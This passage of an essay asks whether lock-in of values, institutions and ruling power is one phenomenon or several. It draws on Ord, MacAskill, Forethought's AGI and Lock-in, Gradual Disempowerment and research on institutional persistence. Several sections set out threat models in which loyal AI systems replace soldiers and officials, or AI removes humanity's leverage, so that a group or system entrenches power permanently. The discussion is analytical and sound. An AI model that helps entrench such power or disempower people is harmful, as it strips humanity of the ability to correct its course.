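# Is lock-in one phenomenon or several? The freezing of values, institutions and power

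## What is said to lock in, and what would make it one phenomenon

In writing on the long-term future, lock-in is an event or process after which some important feature of society is very likely to stay within a narrow range for at least thousands of years, and many writers have millions in mind. Economists use the term for technical standards that users find too costly to leave. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, and several researchers on advanced artificial intelligence, apply it to the moral views that guide whole societies (value lock-in), to their laws and offices (institutional lock-in), and to whoever rules them (power lock-in).

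The lock-in of values, institutions and rulers may be one phenomenon. All three have changed throughout history, perhaps because of the same upheavals, in which case an end to the upheavals would stop all three from changing. They may instead be separate phenomena, each with its own cause, that are alike only in outcome. Or one may control the others, so that fixing a society's values, for example, would also fix its laws and rulers. The answer determines whether one safeguard could be enough to keep the future open.

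MacAskill's best-known image suggests that lock-in is a single process. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he compares society to molten glass that is still soft but might at some point cool and set. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a review on the academic group blog Crooked Timber, identifies the historical claim behind the image as "early plasticity, later rigidity" and presents value lock-in as one case of that rigidity. It is far from obvious, though, that a society sets as a whole, as a piece of glass does.

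### A family, a constitution and a creed

A kingdom might have a ruling family, a written constitution and an official creed. The family holds power. The constitution is an institution. It sets the rules for royal succession, parliament's powers and its own amendment. The creed is a set of values so far as the people who run the country believe it.

Any one of the three can end while the other two last. The family can die out, and parliament, following the constitution, can crown a stranger of the same faith. The king can abolish the constitution and rule by decree in the name of the same creed. The court can lose its faith over three generations while the same family reigns under the same constitution. The kinds are easiest to confuse in this last case. An article that declares the creed official is part of the constitution, so it can outlast belief by centuries, and belief can also survive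 its repeal.

Values, institutions and power have not always lasted together in real states. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) gives an English example, in an essay MacAskill wrote for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Mary I had Protestants burned at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Mass; a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed scores of Catholics. Both queens were Tudors, so the official creed reversed while the dynasty and the crown remained. In the United States, the founders wrote liberal values into a constitution. MacAskill observes that those values have lasted, "in modified but recognisable form", for some 250 years, although no family has held power there for nearly as long.

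### Path dependence, and how a thing can settle without being stuck

Every definition of lock-in draws on path dependence, the idea that later outcomes depend on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise. A textbook model called Pólya's urn makes this exact. An urn holds one red ball and one blue. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The share of red balls always settles at some value, which at the outset is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. The early draws have the most influence on that value. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, 500 of them red, the final share will almost certainly lie between 45 and 55 per cent.

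No rule in this game forbids change. The next ball can always be blue, and so can the next hundred. The share has stopped moving only because each draw now changes it so little. Something can therefore become extremely predictable without anyone being trapped, and much of the disagreement over how to define lock-in is about whether predictability alone is enough.

### What the definitions cover

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's long-term potential, sorts existential catastrophes by which aspects of the future they lock in. Extinction locks in a world without people, unrecoverable collapse locks in a world without civilisation, and unrecoverable dystopia locks in a civilisation in some terrible form. Ord counts key aspects of the future as locked in when they have become "almost impossible to change". Because this is a test of ability, it must specify whose ability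 counts. In the kingdom, the king can perhaps abolish the creed with a signature, but a subject cannot.

MacAskill's 2022 book has a narrower target, value lock-in, and a different test. *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, a review in the magazine Reason, quotes his definition of value lock-in as an event that causes one value system, or one set of them, "to persist for an extremely long time". This definition doesn't require that the values be impossible to change. The reference page *Value lock-in* on EA Forum, a discussion site where much of this debate takes place, is closer to Ord's wording. It defines lock-in as a state in which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered". So even the most specific of the three kinds of lock-in has two definitions. The Reason review gives as examples the founding of a world government and the rise of a dominant AI that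 executes fixed rules. The first is an institution and the second a holder of power, and both appear as ways for values to become permanent.

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, uses "lock-in" for both power and values. It means that key things about society, such as who is in power or which religions and ideologies dominate, stay in place indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. The opposite is "dynamism", where such things change over decades, centuries or millennia. Karnofsky also describes a third kind of future, in which military competition never ends and the most aggressive and hardest-working beings come to populate most of the galaxy. That long-run result is also predictable, but nobody chooses it. Karnofsky reserves "full discretionary lock-in" for futures in which some government or coalition chooses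 what to fix.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023) gives the most careful definition. It is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and the very long-lived institutions that AGI might make possible. Under its definition, a feature of the world locks in at a given time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time and far fewer possibilities keep a non-trivial probability afterwards. The probabilities are those of an imagined observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations run their course, but who still treats the weather, or the DNA of people not yet born, as random. Global value lock-in is the special case where the feature is the values of all powerful actors. It could end, for example when Earth's descendants meet an alien civilisation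 after a billion years, as long as it has lasted at least millions of years and made a substantial difference to how good the future is.

Under this definition, a feature can lock in before it exists, as long as its eventual shape has become predictable. The feature must also have been uncertain beforehand, so stability alone does not qualify. Finnveden and colleagues mention the possibilities that evolution will drive all intelligent life towards maximal reproduction whatever anyone does now, and that moral reflection will lead everyone to the same goal. Either future might be perfectly stable, but if it was certain all along, there was no moment when it locked in.

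They considered Ord's test but rejected it because it requires deciding which options each entity has, which is hard for beings designed to dislike certain changes. An official built to revere the creed could vote to abolish it, in the sense that nothing would stop it, but it never would. They admit that their own definition has a drawback. It puts a ruler who rashly freezes a current best guess in the same class as a society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it remains willing to.

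A still broader definition would drop the requirement that the feature be important. Anything that stays the same for long enough would then be locked in, including the Great Wall of China. This kind of lock-in is easy to measure, but the definition covers far too much. Anyone who adopts it has to add a list of the features that matter, which brings back values, institutions and power.

The differences show up in hard cases. Suppose that the kingdom has come to cover the whole world:

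| Definition | The family reigns for a million years while creeds come and go | The creed lasts a million years while families come and go | Everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Yes, if the throne is a key aspect and almost nobody could take it | Yes, if almost nobody could change the creed | Yes |
| MacAskill's 2022 book (value lock-in) | No | Yes | No: no values are left to persist |
| Karnofsky | Yes | Yes | Doubtful: no society is left |
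| Finnveden and colleagues | Yes for the throne, no for values | Yes, if the outcome was once open | Yes |

The lasting creed is the only case that all these authors count as lock-in, and even that counts only under certain conditions. A reader who assumes they all mean the same thing by "lock-in" will eventually attribute to one of them a claim about dynasties or extinction that the author's definition does not support.

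### Why MacAskill came to find the word awkward

By 2025 MacAskill had doubts about the term "lock-in". *Persistent Path-Dependence* replies to the objection that the effects of present actions wash out over long enough periods, so that only preventing extinction could make a lasting difference. The term "lock-in", though a natural name for effects that do not wash out, suggests a state from which society cannot escape. Suppose the kingdom's queen no longer ages. Every hundred years she reviews the creed, hears the arguments against it, and keeps it, although she could abandon it at any review. For MacAskill, scenarios in which the powerful could change course but won't are among the central ones the concept is meant to cover, and a definition based on impossibility excludes them.

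The obvious repair is to define a locked-in state as any state of society that persists with high probability. This definition depends on how much a state may vary and still count as the same. Allowing too much variation would include cases that nobody would call lock-in, while allowing too little would exclude a society caught forever in cycles of boom and bust. MacAskill describes a further case, in which nothing in particular persists. Either the United States or China becomes the dominant power once there is superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In either event, the system of government might change dramatically over the following ages, but which country came first could still make a lasting difference to the value of the future.

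He thinks *AGI and Lock-in* gives the best available definition, since a fall in uncertainty covers all these cases, but he points out that it amounts to a large amount of predictable path dependence. No sharp line separates "notable" uncertainty from ordinary uncertainty, or a "significant" reduction from a slight one. He therefore prefers the term persistent path dependence, for an effect that meets three conditions. The effect could easily have failed to occur had history gone differently. One should expect it to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, assuming that lifetime is long. And it changes how good one should expect the future to be, even the very distant future.

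Defining lock-in as the upper end of a scale, as MacAskill does, is more accurate, but it also weakens the case for a single phenomenon, as far as a definition can. Tall trees, tall buildings and tall people are all at the upper end of a scale too, but we would not expect them all to be tall for the same reason. MacAskill also distinguishes between things on the scale. He thinks the persistence of values, including values that specify how they should be revised, matters much more than the survival of any particular person or regime.

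### Definition, cause and remedy

Asking whether lock-in is one phenomenon means asking whether the cases share a definition, whether they share a cause, and whether they share a remedy.

Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in in a way that covers values, institutions and power. Their definition also covers two other examples they give: human extinction, and a future in which independent groups send waves of settlers into space in different directions until nobody can ever coordinate them again. Extinction needs no ruler. The scattering of settlers makes a world government impossible, whereas a family that reigned over everyone for a million years would need something very like one. All these cases involve a drop in uncertainty, but the definition doesn't specify what causes the drop. A definition that fits them all is therefore no evidence that one mechanism produces them.

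Ord's dystopias also show that a single category of lock-in can have different causes. *The Precipice* distinguishes three kinds, all of them locked-in civilisations of little or no value. Undesired dystopias persist because people cannot coordinate to leave them, even though almost nobody wants them. Enforced dystopias persist because a small group imposes them on everyone else by force. Desired dystopias persist because people are mistaken about what is good and so want them.

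A shared remedy does not imply a shared cause, or the reverse. Aspirin brings down fevers that have nothing else in common, and a single bacterium may need one treatment in the lung and another in the bone. A rule against irrevocable decisions might protect against all three kinds of lock-in, even if their causes differ. Or the kinds might share a cause and still need separate handling, because a law can limit a ruler's term of office but cannot easily limit how long people hold a belief. One kind of lock-in might also guard against another. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a society may need some stability to rule out bad values for good, and they can see the appeal of an institution that could be changed only by endorsed means, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Institutional lock-in would then protect against value lock-in, a use that is easy to miss if all lock-in is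 treated as a single harmful phenomenon.

### When scientists split a category

Other fields have had to decide whether a familiar word names one thing. Neuroscientists divided memory into two kinds after studying H.M., a patient who could learn new skills but retain no new facts or events after surgeons removed the hippocampus on both sides of his brain to stop his seizures. Craver's *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* (2004) states the rule they followed, which is that if two distinct mechanisms produce what looked like one kind, there are two kinds. Craver limits the rule to mechanisms that differ in type. Either kidney can fail without the other, but no one speaks of two kinds of filtering, because the mechanisms are alike and do the same job. His *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009) adds that deciding whether two mechanisms are of the same type always depends partly on convention.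 Sullivan's *Long-term potentiation* describes the underlying dilemma: a very abstract description hides real sub-kinds, while a fully detailed one makes every brain its own kind.

Machery, in *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, applies a more practical test to psychology's term "concept". On this test, a term that doesn't pick out a natural kind, a grouping about which science can make many causally grounded generalisations, should be dropped unless the benefits of keeping it clearly outweigh the drawbacks. Psychologists use "concept" for prototypes (lists of typical features), exemplars (remembered individual cases) and theories (knowledge of how things work). Machery argues that these have so little in common that few generalisations hold of all three, and that the word leads researchers to waste effort looking for more. Weiskopf, in *The theoretical indispensability of concepts*, answers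 that the same evidence supports pluralism, the view that there are several sorts of concept, and that the word can stay.

Weiskopf and Machery agree on many of the facts about concepts. Taylor (2018) shows in *Emotions, concepts and the indeterminacy of natural kinds* that much of their disagreement is over how finely to describe those facts. All concepts are stored in long-term memory, which Weiskopf counts as an important shared property; Machery replies that the rules for storing and retrieving them probably differ. Taylor concludes that it is indeterminate whether concepts form a natural kind.

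The argument over lock-in could easily stall over how much detail to use in describing the cases. A dynasty, a treaty and a moral belief all last because whatever used to upset such things no longer does, but that description is so broad that it fits the Great Wall nearly as well. If the cases are described in enough detail, no two dynasties last for the same reason. A claim of common cause has to fall between these extremes and be specific enough to be wrong.

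Cases like Tudor England, where the creed changed and the dynasty did not, don't settle the matter by themselves either. This looks like the kind of dissociation that led researchers to divide memory into two kinds, but one kidney can also fail without the other, even though both work the same way. If the same sort of process sustains dynasties and creeds, what historians learn about the survival of dynasties should carry over to creeds, and a measure that prolongs or shortens the life of one should work on the other by the same route. If the measure works on rulers but not on beliefs, or works on both for unrelated reasons, memory is the better comparison.

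## The case for one phenomenon: the forces for change disappear

The best reason to think that values, institutions and rulers could freeze together is that the same events have often overturned them together. When Germany lost the Second World War, its dictator, system of government and official ideology all fell within weeks. Much the same happened to the Aztecs when the Spanish and their local allies conquered them.

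Finnveden and colleagues have listed forces for change, meaning anything that regularly upsets an existing order, and ways those forces could end. MacAskill has done the same. Together the lists are a strong argument for a common cause, although neither was meant to prove that lock-in is one phenomenon.

### What has brought governments down

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues list four reasons why the governments of sovereign states have failed to last: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology, and internal rebellion. They acknowledge that these overlap and that the list is incomplete. They want only to show that past instability is weak evidence against future stability.

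Foreign intervention can end a regime through conquest, as when the Spanish conquered the Aztec empire after it had lasted about a century. Foreigners can also unsettle a state without invading it. Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet visited in 1853. A world government would end both kinds of intervention, since nobody would be left outside it.

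Ageing and death force every dictatorship to change leaders, and the next leader may have different views. In a democracy, new voters replace old ones every year. Medicine might one day stop people from ageing, and AI systems would not age at all. Keeping enough copies of an AI system in enough places could also protect it from accidents and assassins.

New technology changes which values are advantageous. Farming led people to live close together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more willing to accept it. Printing helped Protestantism spread. Technology would stop driving change at technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which all major technologies have been invented. Finnveden and colleagues think this could happen earlier, because once one coalition is dominant and has as many loyal AI systems as it wants, an invention is unlikely to give a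 powerless faction enough of an advantage to win.

Rebellions succeed in two ways: the army or security forces turn on the government or stand aside, or the rebels defeat the supporters who fight for it. A government would be safe from the first if its soldiers and officials were loyal machines, and from the second if it were vastly stronger than its population.

These four forces explain why governments fall, so the argument for one phenomenon has to show that they also change values. This looks easy in the kingdom with a ruling family, a constitution and a creed. An invader or a revolutionary can depose the family, scrap the constitution and ban the creed within months. Printing presses let critics spread pamphlets against all three.

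### Six ways for the forces to end

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill expects civilisation's flux to end because people will gain much more control over the future and fewer events will disrupt their plans. He answers the objection that civilisation will stay in flux because it always has been by comparing it to a roulette wheel, which is wildly unpredictable while it spins but always leaves the ball in a single slot.

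Immortality would give people control by keeping them alive. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. People could also design their successors. They will choose the preferences of the AI systems they build, and perhaps one day those of their children. A dictator would not need to spy on citizens who had been designed never to rebel. Even without a dictator, parents who wanted their children to be good could permanently fix the moral views of their own time. People could also fix their own views by modifying themselves. A zealot might choose to be certain of a religion whatever the evidence, and to want to stay certain.

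Technological maturity would reduce disruption by ending surprising inventions and improving forecasting, so rulers would less often lose power through their own mistakes. Disruption would also decline if power became concentrated in one country or one person. The last of the six, lasting dominance of defence over attack, would end conquest even if no one had defeated all their rivals. Castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, but if whole star systems turn out to be easy to defend, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely.

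The table shows how losing each force would affect each kind of lock-in.

| Force for change | What could end it | Values | Institutions | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign rivals | Concentrated power, or dominance of defence | No conqueror imposes a new creed, and no happier neighbour discredits the old one | No outsider abolishes the constitution, and no rival's success forces reform | No invader deposes the ruler |
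| Ageing and death | Immortality | The first believers stay alive and in charge | The founders remain on hand to interpret their own rules | The ruler never needs an heir |
| Children who disagree with their parents | Designed successors | Each generation holds the creed exactly as the last one did | New officials arrive already attached to the rules | New subjects never want to rebel |
| Changes of mind | Self-modification | Believers make their own faith unshakeable | Officials make their own respect for the constitution permanent | The ruler's inner circle makes its own loyalty permanent |
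| New technology | Technological maturity | No invention favours other values or helps them to spread | The world stops outgrowing its laws | No invention arms a challenger |
| Internal rebellion | Loyal AI systems in place of soldiers and officials | No revolution brings in a new creed | No revolution tears up the constitution | Plotters find no troops to join them |

The core of the case for a common cause is that every row has an entry in every column. The entries vary greatly in importance, though. Self-modification acts directly on beliefs but affects the constitution only through the people who run it, and a palace coup may replace the ruler without changing the creed.

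One force for change can also disappear while another remains. A reader of MacAskill's Forethought summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, objected that several undying institutions with conflicting values might go on fighting, so natural selection would continue among them. The reader is right about immortality, which ends succession but not rivalry. The fighting would stop only if one side won or attack became hopeless, and those developments are separate from immortality.

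### Lock-in escape velocity

A ruling group might not need all these forces to vanish at once. MacAskill uses "lock-in escape velocity" for a political threshold similar to the speed above which a rocket never falls back. Suppose the leaders of a world government can make it very likely that they will stay in power for ten years. They use those years to develop the means to stay for another twenty, and use the twenty to secure another forty. They never have to plan for a million years, because they only have to use each period to secure a longer one.

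Some invented numbers illustrate how much difference this makes. A government with a 10 per cent risk of falling in every decade has only about a 4 per cent chance of lasting 300 years. If the risk is instead 10 per cent per period, and each period is twice as long as the one before, starting with a decade, the government has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years. It has a 12 per cent chance of surviving twenty periods, which is more than ten million years. If the leaders also halve the risk from each period to the next, their government has about an 81 per cent chance of never falling.

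Lock-in can grow in scope as well as duration. A group might at first only keep itself in power, then later fix particular laws. Or the whole world might commit itself to a few minimal moral norms that gradually lead to much more being locked in. MacAskill concludes that the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

Finnveden and colleagues reach a similar view by considering how much effort stability takes. A dominant group could secure a few decades of stability first and centuries later, and put off deciding exactly what to make permanent. If AGI speeds up invention and politics, a single year could bring as many wars and shifts of power as a much longer period does now. Even leaders who wanted only to live out their natural lives in safety would then have to make society far more stable than usual. Much of the work, such as building a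 system to enforce international agreements, is the same whatever level of stability they want, so making society a few more orders of magnitude more stable might take little extra effort.

All of this depends on security compounding, and the argument that it does is mostly about motives. Power helps people protect whatever they value, so they have reason to gain more of it whenever they can. But rulers and their rivals have always had that motive, so it doesn't show on its own that security compounds.

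### One need, removed from three systems

Another argument for a common cause relies on a single factor instead of a list: society's dependence on people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well because they could not run without them. People push these systems in the direction they want by voting, choosing what to buy and going on strike. The systems' dependence on human work and thought may matter even more, but it is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen a society without it. AI could remove this dependence from economies, cultures and states alike.

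Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and for over a century about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to pay for labour. Shops sell what people want because people have money to spend, and most people earn that money by doing useful work. If AI does the work instead, by default the money will no longer go mainly to workers, and production will gradually stop reflecting what they want.

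Culture has also depended on people to hold its beliefs and practise its customs, so a creed that ruined its believers tended to disappear when their community lost out to others. A creed that AI systems wrote, spread and acted on could do people far more harm and still survive.

States have needed taxpayers, soldiers, clerks and much voluntary obedience. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its secret police, and those people can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on oil revenue or similar income and can be less responsive to their citizens. These states are the researchers' closest thing to a natural experiment in what happens when a state needs its people's money less, although such a state still needs their labour and obedience. The researchers have no comparable case for the economy or culture.

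Kulveit and colleagues expect damage in one system to spread to the others, rather than be contained by a healthy system, such as a state that regulates the market. The links that let one system restrain another can spread harm just as well. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both government policy and public attitudes to smoking. Attempts to repair one system can also move the problem to another. Citizens have had a hold over the state because it depended on their taxes. If a government instead taxed the profits of AI and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state, which would give it a hold over them. A government that protected its citizens from AI-made propaganda would likewise gain power over what they read and hear.

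No one has to plan any of this. Companies and states adopt AI to keep up with their rivals, and individuals adopt it because it is patient and affectionate when other people are not.

This account of a common cause is more specific than the list. It explains why strikes, tax revolts, mutinies and desertion could all lose their force at about the same time, since each works by withholding something that somebody needs. It also predicts a rather different result, in which humanity's loss of influence becomes permanent. Kulveit and colleagues expect cultural change to speed up once AI systems take part in it, and laws to grow too complex for people to follow. Power would be locked in through the economy, culture and the state together, while values and institutions could change faster than ever, with no human able to steer them.

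### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that scenarios of this kind contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In them, people see their influence shrink and do very little about it. Jedlička calls this technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts. People have often resisted new technology in the past. The Luddites wrecked power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Recently, Hollywood writers have gone on strike over AI, and protesters have gone on hunger strike or tried to poison the data that AI companies train on.

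Jedlička also doubts that the process would be uniform. The European Union regulates markets and protects workers, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy, and the United States has leaned towards voluntary rules, so AI will probably spread through them at different speeds and with different effects. The "social singularity" of the title is a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, possibly before the AI exists. Such a break could redirect or stop the technology.

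The complaint about passivity is largely fair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss revolt, but mainly to say that AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could suppress it. Yet much of the resistance Jedlička describes relies on leverage that people may lose. Writers, for example, can strike because studios need scripts. Jedlička grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that a crushed uprising can strengthen the existing order, and that some paths may still end in disempowerment. The objection is therefore strongest as a point about timing, because resistance has a good chance while people are still needed and a much worse one afterwards.

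Differences between regimes are a bigger problem for the idea of a common cause. If America, China and Europe automate at different speeds, foreign rivalry remains a force for change even after strikes and mutinies no longer work. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that rivalry is one of the pressures pushing each of them to automate. Both can be true. Citizens would then lose their influence everywhere while states continued to rise and fall.

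### Ageing as a test

If the list describes a common cause, removing one force from it should stabilise values, institutions and rulers through the same mechanism. Ageing is a good test case because researchers have measured what happens when rulers die and estimated what would happen if they did not age.

According to Finnveden and colleagues, the economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. His main cases, given in a 2005 Econlib post, are the Soviet Union, which killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China, where Deng Xiaoping let people return to relatively normal lives and began to move towards a market economy after Mao died. Caplan concludes that "succession is the key to longevity" and that the great technological danger is anything that helps a totalitarian regime solve the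 problem of succession.

Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, came to a much milder conclusion. He describes his method in a podcast interview, *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). Sandberg fitted a Cox proportional hazards model to a database of political leaders. This is a standard tool for estimating how much a factor such as age raises or lowers the risk of an event, here the loss of power. He then used it to simulate a world in which authoritarian leaders do not age. They stayed in power four years longer on average, on top of a typical twelve or so.

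Sandberg explains that few dictators die of natural causes. A new dictator has many enemies and a high risk of losing power. The risk drops as he gets rid of his competitors, stays low for a while, and then slowly rises again, partly because of his age. But it is mostly the uniformed men around him who remove him.

Caplan's and Sandberg's claims look further apart when both are expressed as a yearly risk of losing power. According to Wiblin and Harris, Caplan gave an 80 per cent chance that an immortal Stalin would still have been ruling in 2018. Stalin died in 1953, so this implies a yearly risk of about one in 300. Sandberg's dictators would last sixteen years on average without ageing, which implies a yearly risk of about one in sixteen.

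They could both be right, because Stalin was not an average dictator. By the end of the 1930s he had purged his party of anyone who might have replaced him. An average also includes the many officers who are overthrown by other officers within a year, so it shows very little about the rare ruler who has removed every threat to his rule except illness and old age. A researcher interviewed by the news outlet Meduza (2023) described this pattern among personalist rulers, whose regimes depend on one person more than on a party or an army. Coups sometimes topple them early on, but after twenty years in office, they mainly leave power by dying.

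Long-serving rulers may also be becoming more common. Nyrup, of the University of Oslo, finds that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Medicine is one possible reason. Dictators may also have become better at avoiding removal. If so, ageing now accounts for a larger share of the risk to their rule.

The test gives a different result again for institutions. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor examined all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012, in a study summarised in *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016). In 87 per cent of cases, the regime remained intact through the following year. Even in personalist dictatorships, where a death does the most damage, about 80 per cent of regimes survive, according to the Meduza interview. In *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor concludes that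 most changes of leader create an opening for regime change, but that a death in office does not.

The apparent conflict with Caplan arises because one measure is whether a regime survives and the other is whether it changes course. The Soviet Communist Party ruled for nearly four decades after Stalin's death, and the Chinese Communist Party still rules today. Both regimes would count as having survived, though both changed course dramatically. A dictator's death ends his own rule, usually spares the regime, and sometimes transforms what the regime stands for. Ageing therefore affects power, institutions and values, but to very different degrees.

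The evidence for a large effect on values is also the thinnest, and consists mostly of two famous successions. Sandberg suspects that immortality would do more harm in universities than in dictatorships, since professors who never retired could keep their positions forever. But he describes the research on whether science advances "one funeral at a time" as mixed, and old professors do accept some new theories. He proposes term limits for immortal professors, which would change who holds a post but would not directly change what anyone believes.

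### An invented example with yearly rates

In an invented example, a country's dominant values have a 1 per cent chance of changing each year, and its ruler has a 10 per cent chance of falling. Generational turnover accounts for 0.6 percentage points of the risk to values, and ageing accounts for 1 point of the risk to the ruler. If the yearly risk stays constant, the expected duration is one divided by that risk, so values last 100 years on average and rulers last 10.

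If ageing ended, and with it the turnover of generations, the annual risk to values would fall to 0.4 per cent and they would last 250 years, two and a half times as long as before. The risk to the ruler would fall only to 9 per cent, and rulers would last about 11 years, barely longer than before.

| Forces that end | Expected duration of values | Expected duration of a ruler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 years | 10 years |
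| Ageing only | 250 years | 11 years |
| Everything except ageing | 167 years | 100 years |
| Everything except a remaining risk of 0.01 per cent a year | 10,000 years | 10,000 years |

Ending ageing would hardly matter to a ruler who is likely to fall in a coup anyway, but it would remove the last limit on one who has eliminated coups, invasions and revolutions. So Sandberg's average can be so small while Caplan's fear about Stalin remains reasonable. Values and rulers last equally long only when almost every force for change has disappeared for both. Even then, with a remaining risk of one in ten thousand a year, they would last 10,000 years on average, far short of the millions that many writers have in mind.

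The example treats the forces as separate amounts that add up, but real forces interact. On Econlib, Caplan describes the dilemma of a totalitarian regime with free and prosperous rivals. It must let its future leaders learn from the outside world or fall behind, but what they learn weakens their faith. A world government would therefore make succession safer as well as ending war. Ending ageing alone might do the opposite. Sandberg's men in sunglasses put up with waiting partly because the old man will die one day, and they have less reason to wait if he never will.

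The case for a single freezing therefore depends heavily on the forces ending at nearly the same time. If immortality came a century before the end of coups and wars, the imaginary country would probably keep the same values throughout that century, while its rulers would fall about nine times. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the world's values might settle without any special effort, but only if technology is mature, humans are immortal, anyone can cheaply and reliably align AI systems with any goal, and no goal gives the systems that pursue it a competitive advantage. MacAskill expects the relevant changes to come close together, because AGI would speed up technological progress so much that society would go through many of them within years or decades.

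## The case for several phenomena: each kind is kept going differently

A list of forces for change explains how governments and creeds end, but not what keeps them going until then. Sociologists and political scientists were studying that question decades before anyone applied the word "lock-in" to the long-term future. They usually answer that things last for different reasons, and that the reason affects what would end them. Anyone who thinks lock-in is several phenomena can draw on this research, though most of it covers decades or centuries rather than millions of years.

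### Causes that are still at work and causes that have gone

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, in *Constructing Social Theories* (1968), distinguished two ways something can last. One is that its original cause is still operating. In the imaginary kingdom, farmers might pay a grain tax because soldiers come for it every autumn, as they did in the first year. The farmers would stop paying if the soldiers stopped coming.

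The other is that the thing now sustains itself without its original cause. A conqueror may have forced the creed on the kingdom four centuries ago and then gone home, but parents still teach it to their children because their own parents taught it to them. Teaching is the creed's reproduction mechanism, the process that keeps an arrangement going after its original cause has gone.

The political scientist Kathleen Thelen (2013) draws on Stinchcombe to argue that the factors that create an institution may differ from those that sustain it. A historian could know why the kingdom adopted its creed without knowing why the creed has lasted. Stinchcombe also distinguished several forms of self-perpetuation, separating explanations based on an institution's function from those based on sunk costs, meaning past spending that nobody can recover.

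### Four reasons for an institution to last

In *Path dependence in historical sociology*, Mahoney (2000) sorted explanations of institutional persistence into four types: utilitarian, functional, power-based and legitimation-based. In *Pfadabhängigkeit ist nicht gleich Pfadabhängigkeit!* ("Not all path dependence is alike!"), Beyer (2005) asked how each of these mechanisms, and others, could fail.

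An institution persists for utilitarian reasons when each person benefits from keeping it, given what everyone else is doing. The QWERTY keyboard is the standard example. Its designers arranged the letters largely to stop mechanical typebars from jamming, a problem that computers do not have. Typists still learn the layout because most keyboards use it, and manufacturers still use it because most typists know it. Economists dispute whether it is worse than its rivals, but it could persist this way even if it were the best. According to Beyer, such arrangements can end when switching becomes easy, when a rival is much better, or when people start to expect everyone else to switch. Compact discs had no clear advantage over vinyl at first, but buyers adopted them because the music industry made clear that it would stick with them.

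In a functional explanation, an institution lasts because of what it does for a larger system. Mahoney's example is Immanuel Wallerstein's theory of the world economy, in which a European form of capitalism prevailed over a possible Chinese form largely by chance, although the Chinese form might have served the system better. Mahoney considers functional persistence the most stable of the four, and expects it to end when an outside shock changes what the system needs. Beyer thinks Mahoney overlooks failures from within. For example, drawing water for a village in a dry region can lower the water table until the well no longer works.

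Some institutions last because the people who benefit from them have the power to impose them on everyone else. Mahoney cites William Roy's history of American business as an example. Around 1830, a series of chance events weakened the position of state enterprises and helped private companies. The new class of business owners then used its power to promote private enterprise. Such institutions end when the make-up of the elite changes or when the groups beneath it grow stronger.

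Legitimation means that people keep an institution because they think it right or feel obliged to. In a case that Mahoney takes from Karen Orren, the young United States adopted English labour law, which treated workers as servants of a master. The political and economic elite already held more liberal views, but the courts applied the law strictly because it was the law. They gave it up only in the 1930s, after collective agreements had become important. Beyer infers that such belief can give way when a rule plainly conflicts with its purpose, or when people learn of other traditions and realise that their own could have been different.

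The kingdom's constitution could last for any of these four reasons. If it lasts because merchants have written all their contracts under it, a cheap way to convert the contracts would endanger it. If it lasts because the army defends it, a mutiny would endanger it. If it lasts because people revere it, a brilliant sermon against it could be fatal, but the same sermon would hardly affect the merchants, and would matter to the generals only if it swayed their soldiers. Someone who knew only that the constitution had stood for 300 years could not tell which of these threats to expect.

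### How many mechanisms?

There may be more than four mechanisms. Sarigil argues in *Showing the path to path dependence* that habit is a distinct one, because people often repeat what they did before without weighing the costs or asking whether it is right. Beyer lists seven, including the advantages institutions gain from fitting together and the safety of doing what similar organisations do, and wants researchers who claim path dependence to say which mechanism they mean. Jedlička makes a similar demand of AI forecasts, and treats lock-in as only one of several social mechanisms they should consider.

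*Institutional Failure Modes* (Bellanca, 2026) raises a more serious difficulty, that the mechanisms may not work separately. On this account, an institution becomes self-sustaining only when incentives, shared norms and durable organisations support one another. Without shared norms, it is vulnerable to a crisis of legitimacy; without incentives, its resources drain away; and without organisations, its practices drift.

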